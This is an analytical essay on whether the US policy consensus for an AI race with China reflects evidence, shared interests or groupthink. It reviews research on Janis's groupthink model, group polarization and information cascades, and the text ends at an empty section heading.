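# Groupthink and expert networks behind the US case for an AI race with China

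## What the racing consensus claims and who holds it

The racing consensus is the view that the United States is in a race with China for advanced artificial intelligence and must win it. This view is widespread among American AI developers, think tanks and officials, and among both Republicans and Democrats. Its holders agree much more on the need to win than on what winning would mean. They have used it to argue for lighter regulation of AI companies, faster military adoption and limits on what American firms may sell to China.

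*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the racing view, collects a good cross-section of the people who hold it. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made "dominance in this global race" the main goal. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. Republican Senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China by out-innovating it without European-style rules, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Industry lobbyists invoked the race to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

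Developers say much the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail".

Agreement this broad could mean that the case is strong, that the people who hold this view share an interest, or that they took it from one another, and breadth alone doesn't show which.

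### The basic terms

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on which one the forecaster uses. Amadori and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that can automate most human tasks and "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field.

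CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September 2026. A "super intelligence chip" in a Commerce Department document is therefore an AI chip of the kind already on sale, and an official who speaks of the super intelligence race may not be referring to superhuman AI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could gain lasting dominance over all rivals. A company or country can be ahead for years without coming close to that.

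Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of the chips that labs use to train and run their models. It matters to governments because chips, unlike ideas, are physical goods that officials can count, license and stop at a border. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They date from October 2022, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. A year later the Biden administration widened them to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had engineered to fall just under the original thresholds. In January 2025 it extended licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the extension. That December it also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a strong chip though not the company's best.

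That decision angered China hawks "on both sides of the aisle", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). A China hawk is someone who favours a confrontational US policy toward China. Whether someone is a hawk is separate from their views on AI, including whether they expect AGI next year or decades from now.

### Five premises

Speeches rarely spell out the case for racing. In its strongest form, that the United States must reach the most powerful AI first and cannot afford to slow down, it needs five premises:

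- (a) Very powerful AI is near.
- (b) Whoever gets it first gains a lasting advantage.
- (c) China's government is trying to get it first.
- (d) American speed, or denying China chips, decides who is first.
- (e) The two countries could not agree on a mutual slowdown, or could not verify one.

Premise (a), that superintelligence is near, makes the case for racing urgent. Amadori and colleagues found that some people who expect AI to bring dominance forecast superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. If it were to arrive in 2050 instead, a lead of a few months today would matter little.

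The case for a race depends mostly on premise (b), the lasting advantage, and the usual argument for that premise has several steps. AI systems first take over AI research itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The speed of human researchers then no longer limits progress, so a small lead grows instead of shrinking. The leader uses the resulting systems to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and huge drone swarms. Finally, it uses or threatens to use these to shut down every rival AI programme. Any of these steps could fail even if the others held. Being first is also an advantage only if the people who build such a system can keep it under control, an assumption that Amadori and colleagues find behind every step.

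Policy circles in Washington are still debating the self-improvement step. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat whether fully automated AI research gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or has gradual effects as the central question for chip policy. Anthropic and many technology-policy hawks argue that the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, regards self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development. On the gradual view, a lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any global industry, and Arbel and Tokson conclude that the usual weighing of costs and benefits should then apply.

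Premise (c) is easy to blur because "Chinese competition" can refer to three different claims: that Chinese companies compete with American ones, that China's government wants its AI industry to lead and to sell abroad, and that China's government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. The racing argument depends on the third claim, but people often offer evidence for the other two instead. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of racing, wrote conditionally of what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilises for AGI. Specialists still discuss how far the two countries' strategies differ, as in the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*

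Under premise (d), Washington can speed up its own labs by cutting rules and building data centres, or slow China's by withholding chips. Withholding chips would clearly have some effect. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Chinese companies drew 24% of the country's AI computing power from chips they rented in other countries. But that share doesn't measure how many months of lead the US would gain, which anyone who relies on premise (d) still has to show.

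Many in Washington hold premise (e) without much argument. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute think tank, writes that policy specialists mostly dismiss shared US–Chinese controls, partly because advocates of such controls tend to be naive about what the two governments would accept. He thinks the dismissal goes too far. The premise is narrower than "cooperation is impossible". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models. These measures don't refute the premise, because they don't slow either country down.

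Premises (d) and (e) together can also lead people who worry about safety to support a hawkish export policy. Some of them favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. According to Rhodium Group, they reason that the United States can accept pacing only if China slows in parallel, and that if no treaty can bring that about, chip denial has to do so instead.

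### Two races under one word

People who hold the consensus use "the race" to refer to two different goals. Some want the United States to develop AGI, or more advanced AI, before China does. Others want the rest of the world to use American chips, models and software.

Bessent has made the bluntest recent official statement of the get-there-first version. In September 2026 he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He did not mention AGI, but his claim makes sense only if the loser of the race can never recover, which is premise (b).

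The best current text for the spread version comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. In November 2026, BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Under a programme that supports this commitment, Commerce invites groups of companies to bundle chips, models and applications into packages for foreign buyers, and helps to market them. Seventy-eight groups applied. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said of the effort, "This is a race America has to win", according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The department has since selected 33 of the groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.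 Selected groups receive government support but no guaranteed contract.

The spread version doesn't need most of the five premises. It doesn't depend on when AGI arrives or whether it brings a decisive strategic advantage. It does require that customers who adopt one country's systems tend to stay with them, which Arbel and Tokson doubt, and that China is selling too. So a forecast that AGI is two years away doesn't support the spread version, and a Huawei contract in Latin America isn't evidence about who will reach AGI first. An official who switches between the two versions mid-speech can combine the urgency of the AGI race with sales figures from the export race without making a complete argument for either.

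The two versions conflict over chip sales to China. Someone racing to AGI sees advanced chips as the scarce input and selling them to the rival as absurd, while someone who measures victory in market share sees China as a very large market. Huang long argued that exports would keep China dependent on American technology, but GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that China is already dependent and is building its own chip industry regardless. The cabinet is also split, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling chips to China and Bessent more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent has since played down the difference. Commerce approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House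 committee figure reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

The version of the racing argument a person holds only loosely predicts their position on chip policy. Someone can favor selling American technology to every country except China. Drexel, for example, wants the United States to spread AI that carries democratic values, and he also wants to stop American companies from helping China's AI sector.

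US policy in early December 2026 reflects both versions. Washington licenses sales to China of chips up to the H200, but a November rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a licence before data centres anywhere use restricted chips to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress is close to adding three stricter chip bills to the annual defence bill. President Trump has also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi Jinping, without giving details.

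### Three explanations for the agreement

People who disagree about chips, and even about what the race is for, still agree that there is one. They may have looked at the same sound evidence and drawn the right conclusion. Shared interests could also explain the agreement, since a race justifies light regulation for the labs, budgets for the military and attention for think tanks. Or the cause may be social, with people adopting the view because those around them hold it, or keeping quiet about their doubts because voicing them is awkward.

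Critics of the consensus disagree on whether interests or a social process explain it. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race gives labs "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety, which is an explanation based on the labs' interests. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, also reasons from interest, but he means the country's interest in its position in the world economy. He adds that lawmakers often treat the case against chip sales as a foregone conclusion, which would fit a social process just as well. Drexel, who does not object to competing with China, complains that leaders almost never examine their own view of the competition.

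Guessing at motives will not settle this. Four signs are open to observation, and each explanation predicts something different about them.

| Sign | If sound evidence | If shared interests | If social process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of opinions | People reach the view separately, from different data | Positions follow who gains, and move when the gains move | Many endorsements go back to a few sources |
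| Access for knowledgeable opponents | Opponents get a hearing and an answer on substance | Opponents get a hearing when they bring money or votes | Opponents are absent, or insiders wave them off as naive |
| Cost of dissent | Dissenters lose arguments and keep their standing | Dissent costs contracts, clients or funding | Dissent costs reputation and invitations |
| Formal challenge | Someone has attacked the premises in earnest and published the result | Reviews stop short of the premises that pay | Nobody has the job of attacking the premises |

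No single row is enough to show which explanation is right. If the view had survived a serious formal challenge, that would support the evidence explanation, but without such a challenge, interest and social pressure remain equally possible. Telling those two apart requires checking whether people who gain nothing from the view, or whose interests run against it, hold it anyway. The explanations can also all be true at once, of different people or of the same person. A belief that spread socially may still be correct, but its popularity is not evidence for it.

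Evidence and politics are hard to separate in Congress's recent turn towards export controls. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed from the defence bill a measure giving American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Weeks later the administration cleared the H200 for China, and most Republicans stayed quiet, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times. Then, in November 2026, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over the diversion of chips to China. The Republican leaders of both chambers now said new limits were likely. They had some fresh evidence, and more followed when Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. But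 Nvidia was also a much weaker opponent by then, and the incoming Democratic majority gave Republicans a reason to write the terms first. The evidence showed that chips were reaching China despite the controls. Whether selling chips to China helps or hurts the American position is a separate question, and Huang's main argument on it, that a ban hands Huawei a protected home market, was no stronger or weaker than a year earlier.

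## Checking for groupthink with Janis's model

Groupthink is the best-known version of the social explanation. William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, and Irving Janis, a research psychologist at Yale, published the theory in the early 1970s. Janis used the word to mean that a cohesive group strives so hard for agreement that its members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is little more than that people agree too readily. He described a chain of causes inside a decision-making group, and an observer can look for each one.

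### Janis's causal chain

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), a critical review of the theory, lays out the full chain. Antecedents, the conditions under which the group works, produce a tendency to seek agreement. This tendency shows up as symptoms in how members think and behave. The symptoms lead to defects in the decision, which make it unlikely to succeed.

The first antecedent is cohesion. Janis held that groupthink cannot occur without it, though a cohesive group may also decide well. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) explain in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that by cohesion he meant a desire for the rewards of staying in a pleasant or prestigious group. Four more antecedents are structural faults: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it is not required to follow a methodical procedure, and its members share a background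 and an ideology. The last two antecedents are sources of stress. One is an outside threat combined with little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's. The other is low confidence because members have recently failed, find the task too hard or see no morally acceptable option.

One of Janis's main cases was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had been in office for less than three months. Janis wanted to know how Kennedy's able advisers had come to approve such a poor plan.

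Janis identified eight symptoms. In two of them, members overrate the group by feeling invulnerable and taking its morality for granted. By his account, Kennedy's circle was fresh from an election victory and thought luck was on its side. Another two are forms of closed-mindedness, in which members together explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. The advisers assumed that Castro's air force was ineffective and that the exiles could retreat to the Escambray mountains if the landing went wrong, though the mountains were some eighty miles away across swamp.

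The remaining four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity. Members censor their own doubts, their silence creates an illusion of unanimity, the group puts pressure on anyone who objects, and self-appointed "mindguards" shield the group from unwelcome information. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected to the plan in writing but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. Janis counted Robert Kennedy as a mindguard.

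The symptoms lead to seven defects in decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and doesn't examine its objectives properly. It doesn't re-examine the risks of its preferred choice or the merits of options it rejected early. It searches poorly for information, favours the information that suits it, and makes no plan for things going wrong.

Janis's contrast case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and many of the same advisers learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. They compared several responses, argued for days over an air strike and a naval blockade, and chose the blockade. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that his view would not steer the discussion. The group was still cohesive and the threat was far greater, so Janis attributed the better decision to how the group worked.

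### What the tests found

Janis's model is famous, but researchers have tested it relatively little. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counts fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years.

*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) is the most thorough study of historical cases. It examined ten decisions using a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the group. It then compared each group's profile with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful, "vigilant" decision making. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review by a defender of the theory, reports that the results supported all seven of Janis's own classifications, five as groupthink and two as vigilant.

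The three added cases are a better test, because Janis had named them as likely examples without analysing them. Only the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted. The other two were the American operation to free the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized, and the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran.

Tetlock's team also used a causal model to estimate the strength of each link in the chain. Structural and procedural faults led strongly to agreement-seeking, which led to symptoms and then to defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation contributed little, and the team suggested a simpler model without them. All of the team's findings are weakened by the coders' reliance on books and articles written by people who knew how each decision had turned out.

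In a 1989 study that both reviews describe, McCauley asked whether members of these groups had sincerely accepted the group's view or had only gone along with it. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, which he counted as groupthink, and then carefully worked out what that response should be. Of the six decisions he counted as groupthink, only the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam involved compliance without private agreement. In the other four, members believed what they said. So even if a search found no officials who privately doubt the race with China, groupthink would still be possible, because group pressure can lead people to hold a view sincerely.

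McCauley's counts give weaker support to the antecedents. All eight decisions came from cohesive groups under external threat, so neither cohesion nor threat could distinguish the good decisions from the bad. The other six antecedents on his list were present in 21 of 36 possible instances across the groupthink decisions, compared with 5 of 12 across the two vigilant ones. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the groupthink count drops to 15 of 30.

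Janis helped test the last link in his model, between defective decision-making and bad outcomes. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) checked presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for the seven defects, and had outside experts rate how each crisis turned out. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) objected that the study's sources on the Cuban missile crisis, its best-documented case, looked incomplete in the light of new evidence. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Even if the original result stands, it shows only that sloppy decisions tend to turn out badly, and groupthink is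 one of several possible causes of sloppy decisions.

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, built on the 1987 study by asking what had produced the defects. A lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures predicted them, as did all three families of symptoms (overrating the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity). Recent failure did not predict them, and neither did similarity among members, which McCauley had found to be one of the better predictors. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 newer decisions, from 1975 to 1993, and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. Stress and time pressure again mattered very little, but the group's structure and handling of information did matter.

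The laboratory results are worse for Janis. *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables* (Park, 2000) is the only study here that measured all 24 variables in the model. Park formed 64 groups of four people for the experiment, videotaped their discussions and analysed what they said. The data confirmed 2 of the model's 23 predictions. According to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), 7 of the others had statistically significant results in the opposite direction, which leaves 14 with no significant result either way. However, four people who have just met can't have much of the loyalty that Janis had in mind.

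Studies of groups with more shared history have not supported Janis's claim that cohesion makes groupthink more likely. In an experiment by Leana, which Turner and colleagues describe, groups of students who had worked together for 15 weeks shared more information than groups of strangers. This may be because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know. Esser also cites a pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

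Turner and colleagues produced bad decisions by combining cohesion with a threat. They gave some groups a shared label and had members discuss what they had in common. They also told some groups that training classes would watch a video of them if they performed poorly. Groups with both the label and the threat decided badly, but so did groups with neither. In a further experiment, threatened groups did better when they had a ready excuse for failure. The researchers concluded that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's image.

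The effect of leadership has been the most consistent finding. In the experiment in *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is partly true by definition, since a leader who closes off discussion leaves the group with fewer alternatives.

Newer evidence has also weakened Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs. In a 1998 paper that Turner and Pratkanis introduce, Kramer reexamined that decision and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis lacked. He argues that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. Both decisions may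 still have been badly flawed, but more because of the presidents' political motives than because their advisers deferred to one another. The same could be true of the racing consensus, since an official who backs the race to avoid looking weak on China is protecting a political interest, which can look like groupthink from outside.

### Whether the label explains anything

Aldag and Fuller object mainly to how researchers identify groupthink. Researchers usually start with a decision known to have gone badly, then look for signs of groupthink. But people who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad. And unless researchers also examine successful decisions, they can't tell whether the signs are less common in those. Aldag writes that, at its loosest, groupthink comes to mean whatever happened before a bad outcome, so every failure counts as evidence of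 it.

Esser and Lindoerfer, for example, found 88 statements in the official report on the space shuttle *Challenger* accident that bore on some element of Janis's model. Twice as many pointed to groupthink as pointed away from it. But none concerned whether the group was cohesive, which Janis considered necessary for groupthink. The researchers acknowledged that the defects they found might fit any theory of poor decision making.

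Esser answers that groupthink is a syndrome, which an observer recognises by the overall pattern, and that some symptoms may not apply to a given case. For example, a group with no enemy can't stereotype one. He concedes that research has not validated the theory and says it is too early to accept or reject it.

The Iran rescue gives some support to both sides. A fairly casual 1984 study found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the decision to attempt it. Tetlock's team used a stricter method and concluded that the decision was not groupthink, even though the mission had failed. So someone using the model can conclude that a failed decision was not groupthink, but only if they apply it carefully.

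Baron's 2005 revision keeps the symptoms but drops most of Janis's conditions for them. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reports Baron's view that groupthink occurs in far more settings than Janis envisioned. On this account, the symptoms arise in ordinary groups without strong cohesion or a crisis, which would explain why cohesion has predicted groupthink so poorly in tests. But if most committees censor themselves and overrate their agreement to some degree, finding that an AI commission did so doesn't show that it reasoned worse than other committees or that its conclusion was wrong. An observer would need a comparison, such as the same commission's work on a less charged subject.

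In one respect, the racing consensus is easier to judge fairly than the cases Janis studied. Nobody yet knows how the policy will turn out, so a researcher can't infer a bad decision process from a known failure. A researcher who already dislikes the policy could still assume the process was bad, so it helps to write down what would count as evidence of groupthink before reading the records.

### Which groups the model fits

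Janis's model applies to a small decision-making group with known members, a leader, meetings, and a decision made on a specific date. Several groups behind American AI policy meet this description. One is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a fifteen-member panel that Congress created in 2018. Others are the White House staff who wrote the July 2025 AI Action Plan and the officials who settled the sale of H200 chips to China that December. The leadership of a single frontier lab would also fit when it decides, say, whether to hold back a model despite Chinese competition.

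Even here, the model fits imperfectly. Aldag stresses that Janis meant the theory for extremely stressful decisions in which serious threats, and often a shortage of time, rule out careful thought. A commission that takes testimony for two years has time to think carefully, even if its members feel threatened by China. But stress has predicted little in studies of real decisions, so its absence isn't much reassurance. The structural items, especially leadership and procedure, are still worth checking in a group that had plenty of time.

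An observer also has to choose the right decision to examine. The cabinet's split over chip sales, for example, doesn't show whether anyone in the cabinet questioned the race itself.

The wider policy community doesn't fit the model because its thousands of developers, analysts, congressional staff and officials work for different employers, never meet as a body and have no common leader. They never made a collective decision to believe in the race, so there are no deliberations to check for ignored alternatives or withheld objections. Agreement can still spread among them for social reasons. Discussion among like-minded people can push them towards more extreme views (group polarization), people may follow earlier endorsements and ignore their own evidence (an information cascade), or many may privately doubt a view that each believes the others accept (pluralistic ignorance). Calling all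 three groupthink obscures which one is occurring, and each needs its own evidence.

A finding about a small group may still matter for the community. If a commission reached its view through a poor process and hundreds of people then cited its report, they relied on a weak source. They may have had no way to know that, and the finding would not make them victims of groupthink.

### A checklist for one group and one decision

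Speeches and press releases are weak evidence for most of the items below. Many of the symptoms are private beliefs or things members do out of sight, so minutes, drafts, memos and interviews with people who were present are better sources. Interviews have limits too. In a commercial questionnaire that Esser examined, the scales for individual symptoms were very inconsistent, with reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.46 (1 is perfect).

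Public language about China is a particularly poor guide to whether a group stereotypes its opponent, so a hostile speech about Beijing can't settle that item in Janis's model. In 1979 Tetlock analysed the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than vigilant leaders did, but they were no more negative about their opponents. Tetlock suspected that public statements were too crude a measure of what leaders thought of the other side.

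Some items are also stronger evidence of groupthink than others. Confidence in a decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups, and agreeing with the majority is good when the majority is right. Aldag and Fuller think self-censorship and mindguards are more distinctive of groupthink.

| Item | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Antecedents** | | |
| Cohesion | Members prize their place in the group and fear losing it | Members have little stake in belonging and would leave over a disagreement |
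| Insulation | Only members and allies see drafts | Outside specialists comment before the decision |
| Partial leadership | The leader says at the outset that America must win the race | The leader holds back until the others have spoken |
| No methodical procedure | No record compares options on stated criteria | Minutes or drafts contain such a comparison |
| Similar members | Members share employers, training and outlook | Some members came in with doubts about racing |
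| Threat with little hope of a better option | Members see a closing window and only the leader's way through it | Members thought other options workable |
| Low confidence | Members dwell on a recent setback, the difficulty of the task or a moral bind | Members thought the problem within their abilities |
| **Symptoms** | | |
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members treat victory, or control of the resulting AI, as assured | Members estimate the chances of losing either |
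| Belief in the group's morality | Members assume that an American lead is harmless to others | The group discusses how the United States might misuse a lead |
| Collective rationalisation | Every warning gets a quick answer and changes nothing | A warning led the group to change its text |
| Stereotyped opponents | Internal papers assume a single Chinese aim without evidence | Internal papers weigh rival readings of Chinese intentions |
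| Self-censorship | Memos, diaries or interviews show doubts that members kept back | Members raised the same doubts in the room as in private |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members thought that all agreed, and private accounts differ | Private accounts match the apparent agreement, or members knew who disagreed |
| Pressure on dissenters | Colleagues treated an objection as disloyal or naive | The objector got an answer on substance and kept the same role |
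| Mindguards | Someone kept a contrary assessment from the group | Contrary assessments reached every member |
| **Defects** | | |
| Too few alternatives | The group considered only different ways of racing | The group gave pacing or a negotiated limit serious study |
| Unexamined objectives | "Winning" has no definition | The group says what winning means and what it is worth |
| Preferred choice not re-examined | Nobody returned to its risks after the first agreement | A later meeting reopened the question |
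| Rejected options not re-examined | An option dropped early never came back | The group looked again when new facts arrived |
| Poor information search | Nobody sought evidence on whether Beijing is pursuing AGI | The group questioned experts who were likely to disagree |
| Biased use of information | Contrary evidence was on file and the report leaves it out | The report treats both kinds of evidence with equal rigour |
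| No contingency plans | The group has no plan for a lost lead or a serious accident | The group names events that would make it change course |

If the record for an item is missing, the item should be marked "unknown", because the gap is not evidence against it. Janis wrote in 1989 that to diagnose groupthink, an observer must find "practically all the symptoms", not just a few of the eight, along with the antecedents and the defects. A group that shows only three or four symptoms may well have decided badly, but by Janis's rule it did not suffer from groupthink.

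## Checking whether expert opinions are independent

Janis's checklist doesn't fit the wider policy community, so an observer has to find out how many of the people who agree reached their conclusion independently. If twenty analysts reached the same conclusion after examining different evidence, their agreement strongly supports it. If they all read one report, or copied the first two to speak, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one or two people.

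### Group polarization

Sunstein (1999) describes in *The Law of Group Polarization* how like-minded people grow more extreme as they talk. His example is an imagined online group in which over half the members fear that China is spying and that the US Justice Department is ignoring it. He expects that after some discussion, they will fear something like a conspiracy to cover it up.

He gives two mechanisms, a skewed pool of arguments and social comparison. Members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side, so each of them hears new reasons for what they already half believed and few reasons against it. This can happen even if nobody is timid or insincere. Social comparison works because people care how they look to the group and adjust their positions once they learn where the others stand. Someone who thought of herself as tough on China may find that she is only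 average in this group and take a harder line.

An observer can sometimes tell whether the argument pool or social comparison caused a group's opinions to shift. If it was the argument pool, people change their minds in private too, and hearing the missing arguments should move them back toward their earlier views. Social comparison may shift opinions as soon as people see a show of hands, before anyone makes an argument.

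In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested polarization among 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They formed ten groups, each from a single city. Everyone recorded their views anonymously before and after their group discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples, and a global warming treaty. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also became more alike, which widened the gap between the cities.

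Because the participants answered anonymously, their shift in opinion was probably more than a show of loyalty. But they were ordinary citizens whom the researchers had selected for their politics, and they talked only briefly. Specialists who have argued about chips for years may have already heard most of the arguments, so their views may shift less.

Discussion doesn't always polarize people. Sunstein notes that varied groups of citizens who discuss public issues in the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls" do not systematically become more extreme. He attributes this to the setting, since Fishkin's organisers hand out material with competing claims on each issue, whereas participants in the usual experiments supply all the arguments themselves. A Washington seminar on how to beat China resembles the Colorado groups if everyone invited already thinks that America must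 win. It would be closer to Fishkin's polls if people who disagree about the race had written the briefing papers.

### How an information cascade forms

People can also converge without discussion, just by watching what others choose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

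In their basic model, people choose in turn between two options, each equally likely at the start to be the right one. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half. Everyone sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the two options equally likely flips a coin.

Suppose a series of analysts decide whether to endorse a true claim, and each analyst's signal is right 70% of the time.

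Ana goes first and has only her own signal, so she endorses the claim if the signal is favourable and rejects it if not. Everyone after her can work out her signal from her choice.

Ben goes next. If his signal matches Ana's choice, he does what she did. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin.

Cara chooses next. If Ana and Ben both endorsed the claim, their choices alone make it about 75% likely to be true. An unfavourable signal of her own would lower that to about 57%, still more than half, so she endorses the claim whatever her signal is. Dev, who comes after her, therefore learns nothing new from her choice. He and everyone after him face the same calculation, so they endorse the claim too. This is called an information cascade. Two rejections would start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If Ana and Ben disagree, their choices cancel out and Cara is in the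 same position as Ana was.

The chances for the first pair are easy to add up:

- Both signals are favourable with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105, Ana's is favourable, Ben's is not, and his coin tells him to endorse. So a correct cascade starts with probability 0.595.
- Both signals are unfavourable with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and another 0.105 comes from Ben's coin. So a wrong cascade starts with probability 0.195.
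- In the remaining 0.21 of cases the pair splits and the process starts again.

Every new pair faces the same odds, so the chance that the group ends up in the wrong cascade is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. The general formula is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 0.04%.

An analyst working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others has barely helped. If 15 analysts instead voted at the same time, each using only their own signal, the majority would be wrong only about 5% of the time. Even a majority of three independent analysts would be wrong about 22% of the time, slightly less often than a cascade of ten thousand people.

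The exact figure depends on the rule for ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the field, has undecided people follow their own signal instead of flipping a coin. Ben's choice then always reveals his signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), or 15.5% when signals are right 70% of the time. That is about the error rate of a majority vote among five independent people, and three times the rate among fifteen.

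The order in which people speak matters under either rule. If the first two analysts have favourable signals and the next two have unfavourable ones, everyone endorses the claim, but if the same signals come in the reverse order, everyone rejects it. An early speaker with a reputation for knowing more makes this worse. In the 1992 model, if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies that person and the group uses only one signal. Later people would be better off if the first speaker knew slightly less than they did, because the second person would then use their own signal.

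### Why cascades break easily

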